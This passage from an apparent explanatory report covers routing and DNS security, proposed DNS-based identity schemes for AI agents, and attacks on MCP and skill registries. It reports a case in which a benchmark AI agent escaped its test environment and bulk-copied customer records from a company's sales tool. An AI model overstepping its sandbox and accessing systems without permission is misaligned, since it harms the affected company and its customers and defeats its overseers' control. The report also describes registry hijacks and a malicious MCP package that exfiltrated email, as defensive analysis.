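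The researchers found that this risk first rises and then falls as more networks adopt ROV. A simplified calculation shows why. If each network checks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a network that checks is followed by one that doesn't, as a hidden diversion requires, is *p*(1 − *p*) for two neighbours. This is zero when no networks check, highest when half do, and zero again when all do. Real networks differ greatly in size, so the peak need not be at one half. The researchers think the Internet may now be past the peak, in which case each additional network that checks reduces the risk.

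In a comment on the article, Alejandro Acosta suggested that AS37100 could discard all traffic for the disputed /24. Chen agreed that this would prevent the hijack, but thought it too aggressive for general use because an attacker could use it to cause outages. Anyone able to announce an invalid route for a block could make networks that check route validity discard the block's traffic. The researchers recommend that networks monitor and share the invalid routes they drop.

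In *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013), Robert Lychev, Sharon Goldberg and Michael Schapira studied how well BGPsec and similar protocols work while many networks still use ordinary BGP. They asked 100 network operators how they would rank a signed path against other considerations, then simulated attacks under the most popular policies. In the simulations, signed paths added little to the protection that origin checks already gave.

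A network operator can pay for signing and checking routes and still follow a forged path, because most operators would not put security first. Suppose an operator has a fully signed route through a provider it pays, and an attacker offers an unsigned route through one of the operator's customers, who pays for the traffic. An operator that ranks revenue above security takes the unsigned route. It can't reject all unsigned routes without losing contact with every network that hasn't adopted the protocol.

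### A failed design or an unfinished one?

Specialists disagree about what DNSSEC's slow growth means. Huston considers the protocol too complex, fragile and slow for most services. Signatures make DNS replies larger, so some no longer fit in a single UDP packet and the resolver has to ask again over a slower connection. Collecting the keys for the whole chain of trust adds more delay. He writes that the industry could drop DNSSEC in its current form, but he is reluctant to give up on securing names. He suggests, among other changes, that servers sign each answer as they send it and include the entire chain, so the client needs only one exchange.

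Lewis, who helped to design DNSSEC, also blames the design. In the 1990s servers were so insecure that the designers wanted private keys kept on computers with no network connection. That decision led to signing in advance and to the complicated NSEC records. The designers also expected adoption to begin with individual domains and spread upwards, so they thought little about how a zone and its parent would cooperate. Instead, adoption began at the top, where over 90% of zones now have signatures, compared with under 10% lower down.

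Jantzen and Thomassen think the protocol is sound and that the remaining manual work holds it back. The holder usually still has to enter each new DS record at the registrar by hand. Under the automated method, the holder's DNS software publishes the DS record in the holder's zone, signed with the key the parent already recognises. The parent finds it, checks the signature and updates its copy. For a newly signed zone, which has no recognised key yet, the DNS provider vouches for the first record through a signed zone of its own.

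New IETF guidelines, RFC 10026, add protection against mistakes. Before a registry accepts an update, it should confirm that all the domain's name servers agree on it and that signatures will still validate afterwards. For the first few days, resolvers should cache the new DS record for only 5 to 15 minutes, so that the holder can quickly undo an error. These measures lower both *f* and *O* in the formula. Registries for several country domains, including .ch, .cz and .se, already use automation, but .com and other generic domains need ICANN's approval first.

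A small translation company with no DNS specialist may well want DNSSEC signatures and never add them. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* (2026) argues that upkeep is the main burden, based on a check of 905 domains in twelve sectors. Signing rates were 33.8% for governments, 29.2% for DNS and hosting infrastructure companies, 20.4% for the largest cloud companies and 2.9% for sports brands. This ranking is consistent with organisations signing when it is somebody's job, but the check did not measure how much work signing took. Its rates also can't be compared directly with the 7% rate for all domains, because it covered a selection of prominent organisations.

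The domains google.com, amazon.com and microsoft.com are unsigned, and lack of staff can't be the reason, because these companies could automate the work. SIDN, which defends DNSSEC, infers that they consider an outage a greater danger than the attacks DNSSEC would prevent, which in the formula means that *O* exceeds *L*. SIDN and Lewis want the large operators to explain their reasons.

One benefit of signing has grown since Huston wrote. Certificate authorities have had to check DNSSEC signatures since March 2026, so for an attack that deceives an authority with a forged DNS answer, *v* is effectively 100%, regardless of what users' resolvers do. Shreyas Zare had made the related point, in a comment on Huston's article, that DNSSEC does more to protect a domain's owner than its visitors. If $150 of the $200 loss that remains after HTTPS in the invented example comes from attacks that deceive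 authorities, the benefit of signing rises from $70 to about $168. That is still less than the $370 cost of signing by hand, but several times the $27 cost with automation.

If ICANN approves automation for .com, the two explanations can be tested against each other. If the share of signed .com names then rises from 5% towards the Dutch level, manual work was the main obstacle. If registrars offer free automatic signing and the share barely changes, Huston is probably right that most holders have too little to gain.

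## Domain names as identities for agents

Almost every program that uses the Internet can look up a domain name, and registrars, certificate authorities and resolvers already support the system. Several groups therefore want to use domain names as identities for agents instead of building a new naming system.

### Finding an agent and recognising a caller

When the importer's agent contacts a translator, it already knows the name translate.example, and the server proves with a certificate that it holds that name. The translation agent knows much less about its caller, because an ordinary HTTPS connection requires a certificate only from the server. It sees a network address, which often belongs to a cloud company, and whatever the caller chooses to write about itself.

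WorkOS, which sells login software, had an unknown caller of this kind in October 2026. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), an AI agent first got into one of its internal sales tools on 25 October and on 30 October copied records in bulk, including customers' contact details, account histories and summaries of sales calls. An employee noticed later that day that a connected system had been unusually busy.

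WorkOS published a notice on 2 November without knowing whose agent it was. Within the next three days, a security researcher came forward. The researcher had been running cybersecurity benchmarks when the agent escaped its test environment, and had never meant it to contact WorkOS. WorkOS and an outside forensics firm then matched the researcher's timestamps and request details to the company's logs. If the researcher had kept quiet, WorkOS might never have learned who was responsible.

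In CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, Alan Wallace uses the case to show why agents need identities that can be traced to someone. But an identity scheme would have helped only if the tool had refused callers without an identity. The tool was open to the Internet, accepted a predictable credential meant for local development, and did not limit the number of requests. If it had required a certificate from every caller, either the agent would have failed to get in or WorkOS would have known whom to contact. The choice is harder for a public service such as translate.example, because many of the strangers it would turn away are potential customers.

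### How an agent gets an ANS name

The Agent Name Service (ANS), which began at the domain registrar GoDaddy, is meant to identify agents on both sides of a connection. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, a draft submitted to the IETF in April, describe the registration process. For translate.example it would go as follows:

1. The operator sends a registration authority the agent's domain name, a version number, at least one address where the agent accepts work, and a request for an identity certificate.
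2. The registration authority checks that the operator controls the domain. It uses the same kind of automated test as a certificate authority.
3. The registration authority obtains two certificates for the agent. A public certificate authority issues an ordinary server certificate for translate.example, unless the operator already has one. A private authority issues an identity certificate for the agent's full name, ans://v1.0.0.translate.example.
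4. The registration authority enters the registration in a transparency log like the ones for web certificates.
5. The registration authority sends the operator the certificates and the text of several DNS records, which the operator adds to its zone. The records give the agent's protocols, the address of its card, the address of its log entry and a hash of its server certificate.

The second certificate is necessary because the CA/Browser Forum forbids public certificate authorities from putting a name of the form "ans://" in a server certificate. Browsers don't recognise the private authority, so anyone who wants to check identity certificates must first install its root key. The Forum's limits on certificate lifetimes also don't apply to the private authority. Courtney and colleagues don't require the registration authority to repeat its domain check from several distant places, as public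 certificate authorities now must.

When the importer's agent calls the translator, the translator presents its server certificate, the caller presents its identity certificate, and each proves that it holds the matching private key. The identity certificate gives the translator the caller's ANS name, and with it a domain whose holder it can contact if something goes wrong. The importer's agent can look up the translator's log entry and check that it lists the same server certificate.

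### What the version number shows

Courtney and colleagues want to prevent a supplier from passing a security audit and then quietly changing its model. Ordinary certificates don't reveal such a change, because the domain and the key stay the same. ANS therefore requires a new version number, a new identity certificate and a new log entry whenever the operator changes the agent's code or configuration. An operator who restores older code has to register it as a new version. A development kit reduces this to one command.

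The log records which version the operator declared and when, but not whether the operator declared every change or whether the machine behind translate.example runs the declared code. If the operator switches to a cheaper model without registering the change, both certificates stay valid. Courtney and colleagues leave checks on the running software to future work.

### Bronze, Silver and Gold

The draft has three levels of verification:

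| Level | What the client checks |
|---|---|
| Bronze | The ordinary server certificate |
| Silver | The same, and that the certificate's hash matches a TLSA record in the domain's signed DNS zone |
| Gold | The same as Silver, and that the transparency log contains the registration |

The levels describe what a client has checked, so two clients can reach different levels with the same agent. The Silver check, known as DANE, protects a client when an attacker has tricked a certificate authority into issuing a certificate. That certificate's hash wouldn't match the one in DNS, and the attacker can't change a signed record without the zone's key or control of the domain holder's account.

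This works only with DNSSEC. If the zone is unsigned, an attacker who can forge the address can also forge the hash, so the client has to ignore the TLSA record and rely on the ordinary certificate. The registration authority warns the operator that DNSSEC is missing but completes the registration. Since about 93% of domains lack a complete chain of trust, most could currently offer only Bronze. A client could still check the log for an agent on an unsigned domain if it already has the log's key, but the draft has no level for an ordinary certificate plus a log entry.

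The log check fails open. If the client can't reach the log, it falls back to the certificate and DANE and records that it did so. An attacker who controls the client's connection can therefore bypass the check by blocking access to the log, just as an attacker could block OCSP queries about revoked web certificates. The translation agent can prevent this by attaching a signed receipt from the log to its card. The client can check the receipt without contacting anyone.

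### A fake supplier with a Gold check

Courtney and colleagues begin with the example of a payment agent that has to send $50,000 to a supplier. An attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid certificate for it, so the agent can't tell the two apart.

A basic ANS registration doesn't solve this problem, because the attacker controls the look-alike domain and so can pass the domain check, receive both certificates and appear in the log. If the attacker also signs the zone, the payment agent can complete a Gold check on the fake supplier.

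The draft divides trust into three layers, of which ANS itself supplies only the first, identity. The second is operational maturity, for which outside assessors provide evidence such as security audits. The third is behaviour, such as how reliably the agent has settled transactions and how many disputes it has had. Separate companies would combine evidence from all three layers into scores. A newly registered look-alike domain would have no audits or history, which should make a careful payer suspicious, but an honest new firm would raise the same suspicion.

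An operator can also add its Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies a company. This would help the importer work out whom to sue. The code is optional, and without it an ANS name leads only to a domain, whose public registration data often omit the owner's name.

The draft also requires the registration authority to revoke an operator's active registration when a new operator registers an agent on the same domain. This makes sense when somebody has sold the domain, but a hijacker who passes the domain check once could get a valid identity and also have the rightful operator's registration revoked. The false ROAs at Orange España had a similar effect, because they made the company's genuine routes invalid. The rightful operator could register again, but only someone watching the log would see what had happened.

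### How far ANS has come

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, launched the Agent Name Service (ANS) as one of its projects on 10 November 2026. In its announcement, it described the specification as complete and formalised, but the project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, labels the published specifications as drafts under active development.

The version numbers support the maintainers' description. All seven documents were at version 0.1.0 or 0.2.0 on 19 November, according to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), a French news summary that AI agents wrote from another outlet's article. Three days earlier, a GoDaddy employee had proposed changing their status to "Active", but the project had not yet accepted this. The IETF draft from April expired on 15 October.

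The November documents require less than the April draft. According to Le Fil IA, only the domain name is compulsory, while the identity certificate and the TLSA record are optional. The project has postponed support for Legal Entity Identifiers. An agent verifies another by checking that the log contains the other agent's certificate, that the registration is still valid, and that the other agent holds the private key. It can do this offline with a receipt and a short-lived status token, but in the worst case a revoked agent can still pass the offline check for 2 hours and 10 minutes, which is longer than the two hours the KLAYswap thieves needed.

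The software has also advanced. CircleID notes that a Cloud Security Alliance review in June found that the reference implementation used mock cryptography for demonstration. Developers can now run a registration authority, a log and an offline verifier on their own machines, and can use development kits for Go, Rust and Java. AGNTCY, an agent directory that the Linux Foundation also hosts, can verify ANS identities, though this does not show how many agents in the directory have one.

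ANS leaves each application to decide what an agent is permitted to do. The translator can verify that a caller belongs to the importer's domain, but not that the importer has allowed the caller to spend $5,000. The November documents also exclude delegation, in which one agent passes its authority to another.

### DNS-AID, DNSid and Groundmark

DNS-AID, which the Linux Foundation launched in June 2026, helps a client find an agent's address. The operator gives each agent a domain name that indicates what the agent can do, and publishes a service record (SVCB) with the address and other connection details. A TLSA record gives the hash of the agent's certificate. DNS-AID requires DNSSEC. An operator can use DNS-AID and ANS together, because their records have different names within the zone. Courtney and colleagues write that a client learns where to connect from DNS-AID and whether to trust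 the agent from ANS. Their claim about ANS is too strong, given what a Gold check proves about a fake supplier.

DNSid is mainly meant to show who is responsible for an agent. The owner publishes one signed text record under the agent's domain name. According to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, this is meant to keep the responsible party traceable even after the agent's key or the domain's owner has changed. This matters because a stranger can buy an expired domain and inherit the good reputation of the agent that used it. ANS addresses the same risk by repeating the domain check at every renewal and checking the registrar's data for a new owner.

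Naveed Ihsanullah wrote the draft at Identity Digital, which says it runs more than 34 million domains. In September the company spun the work out as Known. Vint Cerf, one of the Internet's original designers, has advised the effort since July, and Known recently appointed four more advisers to broaden adoption, according to CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity*.

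Groundmark, proposed by Elliot Noss, the former head of the registrar Tucows, has no central registration authority. The agent signs each request, and the recipient finds the public key in a DNS record that DNSSEC protects. A separate identity service confirms who the operator is and has to disclose how it checked. Noss considers this disclosure the main difference from the other proposals. It would let the translator distinguish an operator whose company papers someone had examined from one who had only answered an email.

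### Verisign's case for DNS

Verisign, the company that runs .com, proposed two new types of DNS record in June 2026. An AIDISCA record would hold an agent's address, protocol, abilities and certificate hash. An AIINDEX record would list domain names that have AIDISCA records, so a client that knows one name could find others.

The argument for using DNS is that agents on one company's platform can find each other through its registry, but have no common way to find agents elsewhere. DNS already works across companies and answers in milliseconds. *Proposed New DNS Resource Record Types for AI Agent Discovery*, by Verisign researchers on CircleID, adds that domain names have stayed unique, stable and neutral while the services that use them have changed.

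A practical objection is that an agent's details might not fit in a DNS answer. DNS operators recommend a maximum of 1,232 bytes for an answer sent over UDP, because networks may split larger packets and lose some of the pieces. Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents*, estimated how much space an agent would need:

| Part of the answer | Bytes |
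|---|---|
| Address of the agent | 108 |
| Names of its tools | 494 |
| Protocol | 7 |
| DNSSEC signature (RSA) | 296 |
| Hash of its certificate | 35 |
| DNS header, names and fixed fields | 86 |
| Total | 1,026 |

The researchers had too little data on live agents, so they used substitutes. For the address, they took the 90th percentile of 119,757 API addresses. For the abilities, they searched the source code of 62,739 MCP servers and found tool names in 13,607. They multiplied the 90th percentile of the number of tools, 19, by the 90th percentile of the length of a name, 26 characters. The result is 494 characters, well above the 323 that tool names actually occupied on a server at the 90th percentile. They also assumed RSA signatures, which are large. With the newer ECDSA method, the total falls to 834 bytes.

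The total leaves 206 bytes free, so the tool names could take up to 700 bytes. They need 572 bytes at the 95th percentile and 1,918 at the 99th, so between 1% and 5% of the servers with tools would exceed the limit. Their clients could repeat the query over TCP, which is slower. Seethiraju and colleagues cite failure rates of about 0.1–0.3% for answers over the limit, so size alone is not a strong reason to reject DNS.

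However, the study tests only size. The researchers name three criteria for a discovery system: whether it supplies the necessary information, how many lookups it needs and how fast it is. But they ran no lookups and measured no delays. Their estimate includes the signature on the agent's record but not the keys and DS records that a resolver needs to check it, although a resolver will often have some of those in its cache. Tool names also give little detail about what an agent can do. A name such as "translate_document" doesn't show the importer whether the agent can handle a French supply contract.

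The framework starts after the client has identified or selected an agent. The importer's agent can use a DNS record to find out how to reach translate.example, but it must first learn that name from somewhere.

### Who searches the whole Internet?

The debate at the IETF in Vienna in July 2026 centred on this gap. According to the IETF (2026) minutes, Eric Rescorla said that discovery at Internet scale was "not plausible" and called the question of using DNS "comically premature". He suspected that the group would solve the easy part, which happens to fit DNS, and had no plan for the difficult part. Stephen Farrell doubted that DNS could handle a query such as finding an MRI.

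Defenders of DNS can reply that it doesn't search for websites either. Search engines do that, and DNS looks up the names they return. Courtney and colleagues plan a similar division for agents, in which the ANS log publishes every registration and competing companies build searchable indexes from it. Toerless Eckert made a similar proposal in Vienna. He wanted a standard format that would let someone collect the data in one large database and have an AI system use it to answer complicated questions. John Zinky thought that looking up an agent card from a known name might be doable.

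These replies convincingly defend DNS as a way to look up names. They also concede Rescorla's main point, because they leave the hard part of discovery to whoever runs the index. M. Usama Sardar objected in Vienna that a group working at Internet scale could not leave trust for later, since some of the agents it found would be malicious.

### Agents without a domain

Steven Mih, who builds such systems, told the Vienna meeting that many agents have no domain name, and asked the IETF not to treat those agents as second-class. Sam Betts, who maintains a related software project, noted that an operator may have neither a domain nor a web server.

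One reply is that an agent doesn't need its own domain. The holder of a domain can create any number of names beneath it at no extra charge, so a hosting platform could give each customer's agent a name such as agent7.platform.example. The ANS draft allows a platform to register agents for its customers. But the customer can't take the name, or any reputation attached to it, to another platform.

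In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose that registries add their own suffix to whatever identifier an agent already has. The agent of abc.com would become abc.com.atiagent.cn, and an agent with no domain could use a platform account number or the fingerprint of a public key. Most of the researchers work at CNNIC, China's Internet address registry, or at Alibaba Cloud. Their prototype is fast, handling over 19,000 registrations and 29,000 searches a second, but trust in the system depends on who runs the central root, which approves the registries and can revoke them.

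Project NANDA, which Ramesh Raskar leads at MIT, would use a separate index as its foundation instead of DNS. The index holds a small signed entry for each agent. The entry points to a longer file of signed facts about the agent, which the operator can update without changing the index. In Vienna, Raskar argued for a hybrid. He pointed out that without DNS, different parties may maintain an agent's identity, its card and the machine it runs on, and he wanted a standard that supports this split. In a system built on DNS, the domain holder can control all three.

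An agent can also have an entry on a blockchain, as in ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum. Whoever holds the entry's private key controls it, so a thief can't take it over by deceiving a registrar. But if a thief steals the key, no registrar can give the entry back. Courtney and colleagues want to combine the two approaches by publishing the root hash of the ANS log on a distributed ledger, so that the log's operator can't secretly rewrite old entries.

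A new index or ledger would need rules for deciding who may use a well-known company's name. The domain industry has had such procedures for decades. This is an advantage of DNS, but it doesn't help operators who have no domain.

### The interests of domain sellers

The companies behind these proposals would benefit if every agent's identity depended on a domain name. GoDaddy sells domains, Verisign collects a fee for every .com name, and Identity Digital runs many other domain endings. Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, argues in the Fortune article *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that the Internet already has the blueprint for trust between agents. CircleID lists Cisco, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Infoblox and Salesforce among the eleven backers of ANS. DigiCert sells certificates and Infoblox sells DNS services, so they too may gain business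 from the standard.

The technical arguments may still be right, but this is a reason to look at what the companies chose to measure. Verisign's researchers tested record size, where DNS does well, before the number of lookups or the delay, where competing systems might do better.

The companies' best reply is that the design doesn't lock anyone in. Under the ANS draft, any organisation may run a registration authority, a log or a search service, and the Linux Foundation now oversees the project. The extra income from domains may also be modest, since a firm with one domain can name a thousand agents. The market will be open in practice only if someone besides GoDaddy runs a registration authority that clients accept. To accept one, a client has to install the root key of its private certificate authority, and software makers will probably include only a few of these keys.

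### What the IETF took on

In October 2026, the IETF approved a working group called Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN). Its charter is close to what Jari Arkko had suggested in Vienna, which was to solve discovery from a known and trusted party and leave out random strangers. A client might ask, for example, for all the agents in a shop or all those that example.org provides to its customers.

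The IETF wants the group to define the minimum information an operator should publish, such as the type of resource, how to reach it, which protocol it uses and what services it offers. A query may return a single agent or a catalogue that leads to others, but the contents of catalogues are outside the group's scope. The group must protect the integrity of the information. It will consider DNS and mDNS, a version of DNS for local networks, but has not committed to either.

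DNS-AID and Verisign's records fit this task fairly well, because they help a client that already has a name. Most of ANS and DNSid does not fit, because DAWN's charter excludes managing agents' identities and evaluating trust. DAWN will therefore not help a company in WorkOS's position identify a caller, although it is to coordinate with two IETF groups that work on the identity and authorisation of software. A later charter may add the excluded topics.

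### Required or optional DNSSEC

The schemes differ in how much they depend on DNSSEC:

| Scheme | Role of DNSSEC | If the domain is unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| ANS | Optional | The client ignores the certificate hash in DNS and relies on the ordinary certificate and, if it checks it, the log |
| DNS-AID | Required | The domain doesn't meet the requirements |
| Verisign's records | Protects the agent's details and certificate hash | An attacker who can forge DNS answers can change both |
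| Groundmark | Protects the agent's public key | An attacker who can forge DNS answers can substitute another key |
| Zhang and colleagues | Needed only for the highest of three levels | The client can still check the certificates and the log |

DNSid's record has its own signature, but a signature helps only if the recipient has a trustworthy way to learn the owner's key.

Requiring DNSSEC excludes most domains today, but making it optional gives operators little reason to sign. Zhang and colleagues handle this tradeoff better than the April draft of ANS. Their middle level uses the log and their top level adds DNSSEC, so an operator with an unsigned domain can still reach the middle level. The November version of ANS moves in the same direction by making the log check central and the TLSA record optional.

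This makes ANS easier to adopt, but also makes it depend more on the registration authority's domain check. If translate.example is unsigned, an attacker who forges the DNS answer that the authority receives can register an agent under that name, and the log will record the false registration. The authority could reduce the risk by checking from several network locations, as certificate authorities do.

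Buyers could make signing worthwhile. If large companies' purchasing agents refused to pay suppliers on unsigned domains, those suppliers would lose sales, much as shops without HTTPS risked losing customers when Chrome labelled their sites "Not secure". A single buyer with this rule would mostly shrink its own choice of suppliers, so the change would probably have to come from a payment company or a maker of widely used agent software.

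## False, stale and hijacked entries in agent registries

A registry entry is also a binding. It ties a name to a piece of software or to the address of a service, and that tie can be false even when the name is genuine. Suppose translate.example also offers its translation tool as an MCP server, and the importer looks for it in a public registry. The entry could be wrong in any of these ways:

| Failure | What happens | Nearest precedent |
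|---|---|---|
| Look-alike name | An impostor lists a server under a name that users take for translate.example's | A look-alike domain with a valid certificate |
| Stale entry | The entry points to an account that translate.example has given up and a stranger can claim | An expired domain that a stranger buys |
| Stolen publisher account | A thief logs in as translate.example and changes the software | The registrar thefts of Sea Turtle and the false ROAs at Orange España |
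| Skipped check | The registry accepts an entry without checking that the publisher owns the software | A network that accepts routes unchecked because it can't fetch RPKI records |

ANS and similar schemes offer signed names as a remedy. The holder of a signed name has proved control of it with a private key. Signed names would prevent some of these failures but not others.

### Look-alike names and postmark-mcp

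Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. Postmark had an official MCP server on GitHub, but says it had never published the server on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. The name postmark-mcp was therefore free, and in September 2025 a stranger took it and uploaded a copy of the official code.

The security company Koi, which discovered the fraud, found nothing wrong with the first 15 versions of the postmark-mcp package. Version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address at giftshop.club. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. By those dates, the package was clean for about two days, although Koi describes a publisher who slowly earned developers' trust.

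Koi roughly estimated that the package copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations, assuming that 20% of its 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use. ThaiCERT gives a total of 1,643 downloads. When Koi contacted the publisher, he deleted the package from npm without replying, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

Each domain name has only one holder worldwide, so a look-alike domain must differ from the real one by at least one character. But GitHub and npm assign names separately, so a user who typed postmark-mcp correctly still got the impostor's package. The risk is greatest where a company hasn't published anything itself. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) reports two packages, slack-mcp-server and slack-mcp-server-v2, found at a time when Slack had no official server.

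Under the MCP Registry's rules, only Postmark could have used a name derived from Postmark's domain. This would have protected users whose software accepted only such a name for Postmark's tools. But the impostor could have signed his package under his own name. Koi describes him as a software engineer from Paris who used his real name and had a long list of legitimate projects. Victims could have used the signature to identify whom to sue, but it would have been as valid on the malicious version, 1.0.16, as on the 15 versions before it.

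Such impostors are hard to count because most similar names are innocent. The security company UpGuard (2026) took 43 brand names from verified servers and found between 3 and 15 unverified servers with the same brand name for every official one. A search for HubSpot returned nine servers, only one of which HubSpot had made. Many of the others may be legitimate tools that work with HubSpot and need its name in theirs.

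UpGuard also found misspelt server names in 18,000 public settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and treats them as evidence that users make the mistakes that impostors rely on. But the name in such a file is often a label the user made up, so a misspelling doesn't show that anyone would download from a misspelt address.

### Entries that outlive their owners

Many registries list only a name, a description and a link, usually to GitHub, and don't host the software itself. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, measured how many of these links a stranger could take over. In June and July 2025 they collected 67,057 servers from six registries. Two of these, npm and Smithery, host software. The other four mainly list links, and 99% of their 52,539 servers were on GitHub.

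Li and Gao requested every link and recorded whether the page still existed. They then checked on GitHub whether the account named in the link existed. A missing account matters because GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days. Anyone who then registers the name can create a repository (a project folder) at the old address, and the registry will send users there.

Renaming a GitHub account carries a similar risk. GitHub forwards visitors from the old repository address to the new one, but it also lets others register the old account name. If a stranger registers it and creates a repository with the same name, the forwarding stops and visitors to the old address get the stranger's code.

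| Registry | Dead links | Servers open to takeover after a deletion | Servers open to takeover after a renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 6.75% | 111 | 98 |
| MCP Market | 3.30% | 95 | 50 |
| MCP Store | 0.18% | 5 | 155 |
| Pulse MCP | 0.14% | 1 | 1 |

Li and Gao report 1,379 dead links in all. In their text, they give the share of dead links as 0.14% to 6.84%, but the highest figure in their table is slightly below 6.84%. About 1% of the servers in the four registries, 516 in all, were open to takeover.

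The share of dead links in a registry is a poor measure of the danger. MCP Store had hardly any dead links but the most servers exposed through renamed accounts. Links to an old account name still work because they are forwarded to the new one, so a registry that only tests whether its links load would miss all 304 of these cases. In 139 of them, someone had also submitted a server of the same name under the new account, so users saw two entries and could easily pick the old one.

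Li and Gao did not try to claim any of the accounts, so some may not have been available. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, ran a stricter test on marketplaces for skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that extend what an agent can do. They registered abandoned account names, then entered the old repository names in GitHub's form to see whether GitHub would allow them, without creating the repositories. GitHub would have allowed seven, and 121 listed skills pointed to those seven repositories. The most popular of these skills had 2,032 downloads, but the median was 25 on the marketplace that published figures. The researchers checked only repositories with at least five stars, GitHub's equivalent of a "like", because they had to register each account by hand. They have kept the names so that nobody else can use them.

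An expired domain is a close precedent for an abandoned agent registry entry, but DNS has expiry rules that these registries lack. Domain holders must pay to renew, and cached answers expire within hours or days. A registry entry can stay up for years after its author has lost interest.

Signed names alone would not have helped, because the stranger really does control the old account name and can pass any new test of control, just as the buyer of an expired domain can. The official MCP Registry lets whoever can log in to GitHub as a user publish under names beginning with io.github and that username, so the new holder of an abandoned username presumably could too. To notice the change, a client would have to remember the previous holder's key and reject software signed with a different one. A marketplace can also avoid the problem by keeping its own copy of each package, as Holzbauer and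 colleagues recommend.

### Stolen publisher accounts

The registry mcp.so shows example setups for each server, and its template has a space for a GitHub access token, a kind of password for software. Some developers misunderstood the template and published their own tokens. Li and Gao found nine tokens in 5,659 examples, and five of them still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied a working token could probably have changed the code in its owner's public repositories. Li and Gao reported the tokens to mcp.so and received no answer. When they repeated the search, however, they found only one token, which had expired.

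GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) describes another way to gain a publisher's rights. Publishers can log in to the MCP Registry with a temporary token from GitHub, and other organisations can run their own copies of the registry's software. A token meant for one copy also worked on the others, so whoever ran a malicious copy could take the token of a publisher who logged in, reuse it on the official registry and publish under that publisher's name.

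Nine tokens is a small number, but one account can affect many users. When UpGuard looked for GitHub tools on Smithery, the most used server ran code from the repository of an individual with no evident link to GitHub the company, so everyone who used the server depended on the security of that person's password.

The Sea Turtle hackers changed where a domain name pointed and had to build a false server to receive the visitors. Someone who steals a publisher's account can instead alter the genuine software. The altered version may reach users automatically, because many people start MCP servers with a command that fetches the latest version from npm each time. Checking the name won't reveal the change, because the name, account and address all stay the same.

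Signed names therefore offer no protection here. Signed software can protect the importer if translate.example signs each release with a private key kept away from GitHub and the importer's computer already has the matching public key. A thief with only the GitHub password then can't produce an update that the computer will accept. Virtualizor's update program lacked this precaution.

### CVE-2026-45781: a check that gave way under load

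An entry in the official MCP Registry can point to a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run) in a public store such as Docker Hub. To prove that the entry and the image belong together, the publisher writes the entry's name in a label on the image. The registry then checks that the label matches the entry's name.

Before version 1.7.9, the registry's software skipped this check and accepted the entry if Docker Hub replied that it had received too many requests. According to GitHub's *GHSA-2V5F-5R6W-P67R* (2026), the programmers did this on purpose and wrote in a code comment that they didn't want to block publishers at busy times. The flaw became public in May 2026 as CVE-2026-45781.

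Docker Hub allowed the registry 100 anonymous requests every six hours, and every attempt to publish an image used one, even if it failed. When the allowance ran out, the registry skipped the check for everyone. Ordinary traffic could exhaust the allowance, but an attacker could also do it deliberately. The registry accepted three attempts a second from one address, so an attacker with a free GitHub account could use up the allowance in about 33 seconds and then publish an entry that listed, say, a Microsoft image as its software. The researcher who reported the flaw demonstrated it only on a private copy of the registry.

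The maintainers rated the flaw as low severity, 3.5 out of 10. The attacker could publish only under their own name and couldn't alter Microsoft's image, so anyone who installed it got genuine software. The researcher had proposed a medium rating because users might take the attacker for Microsoft. The postmark-mcp case somewhat supports the higher rating. An attacker could list a respected company's image until people trusted the entry, then release a new version that pointed to their own image, which would carry the right label and pass the check.

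Failing closed would have had little effect on users, since servers already in the registry would have kept working. Publishers would have received an error and tried again later, as they already did with the registry's four other package types. At 100 requests every six hours, the registry could have handled about 400 attempts a day to publish Docker Hub images, and a publisher would have waited at most six hours.

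The bigger drawback of a strict check is that an attacker could have used it to stop everyone else from listing a Docker Hub image, by sending a hundred worthless submissions every six hours. GitHub's advisory suggests that the registry log in to Docker Hub, which would double the allowance to 200, but an attacker making three attempts a second would use that up in 67 seconds. It also suggests queuing the entry and checking it once Docker Hub responds again. If the registry kept queued entries hidden and limited how many each account could submit, honest publishers would wait a few hours at most.

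RPKI has a similar weakness, but failing closed would do far more harm there. In *Stalloris*, Hlavacek, Jeitner and colleagues (2022) sent packets to the servers that hold RPKI records, forging the sender's address so that the packets seemed to come from a network that checks routes. This triggered the servers' limits on how often that network could make requests, so they ignored its genuine requests too. Once its saved records had expired, usually after a day, the network treated the affected routes as "not found" and accepted them unchecked. At least 47% of the public servers were vulnerable. If networks instead rejected every route whose records they couldn't fetch, the same attack would cut them off from all the addresses covered by the attacked server.

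The effects also last for different lengths of time. Once a network can fetch the records again, it resumes its checks and the false route becomes invalid. The MCP Registry checked an entry only when someone published it, so an entry that got in during a busy minute stayed in the registry.

Signed names wouldn't have stopped this attack either, because the attacker used their own name. The link between that name and the image was false, and the label was the only evidence for it.

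### ClawHub, January and February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, often with access to their email, files and passwords. Its users download skills from a marketplace called ClawHub, where anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish.

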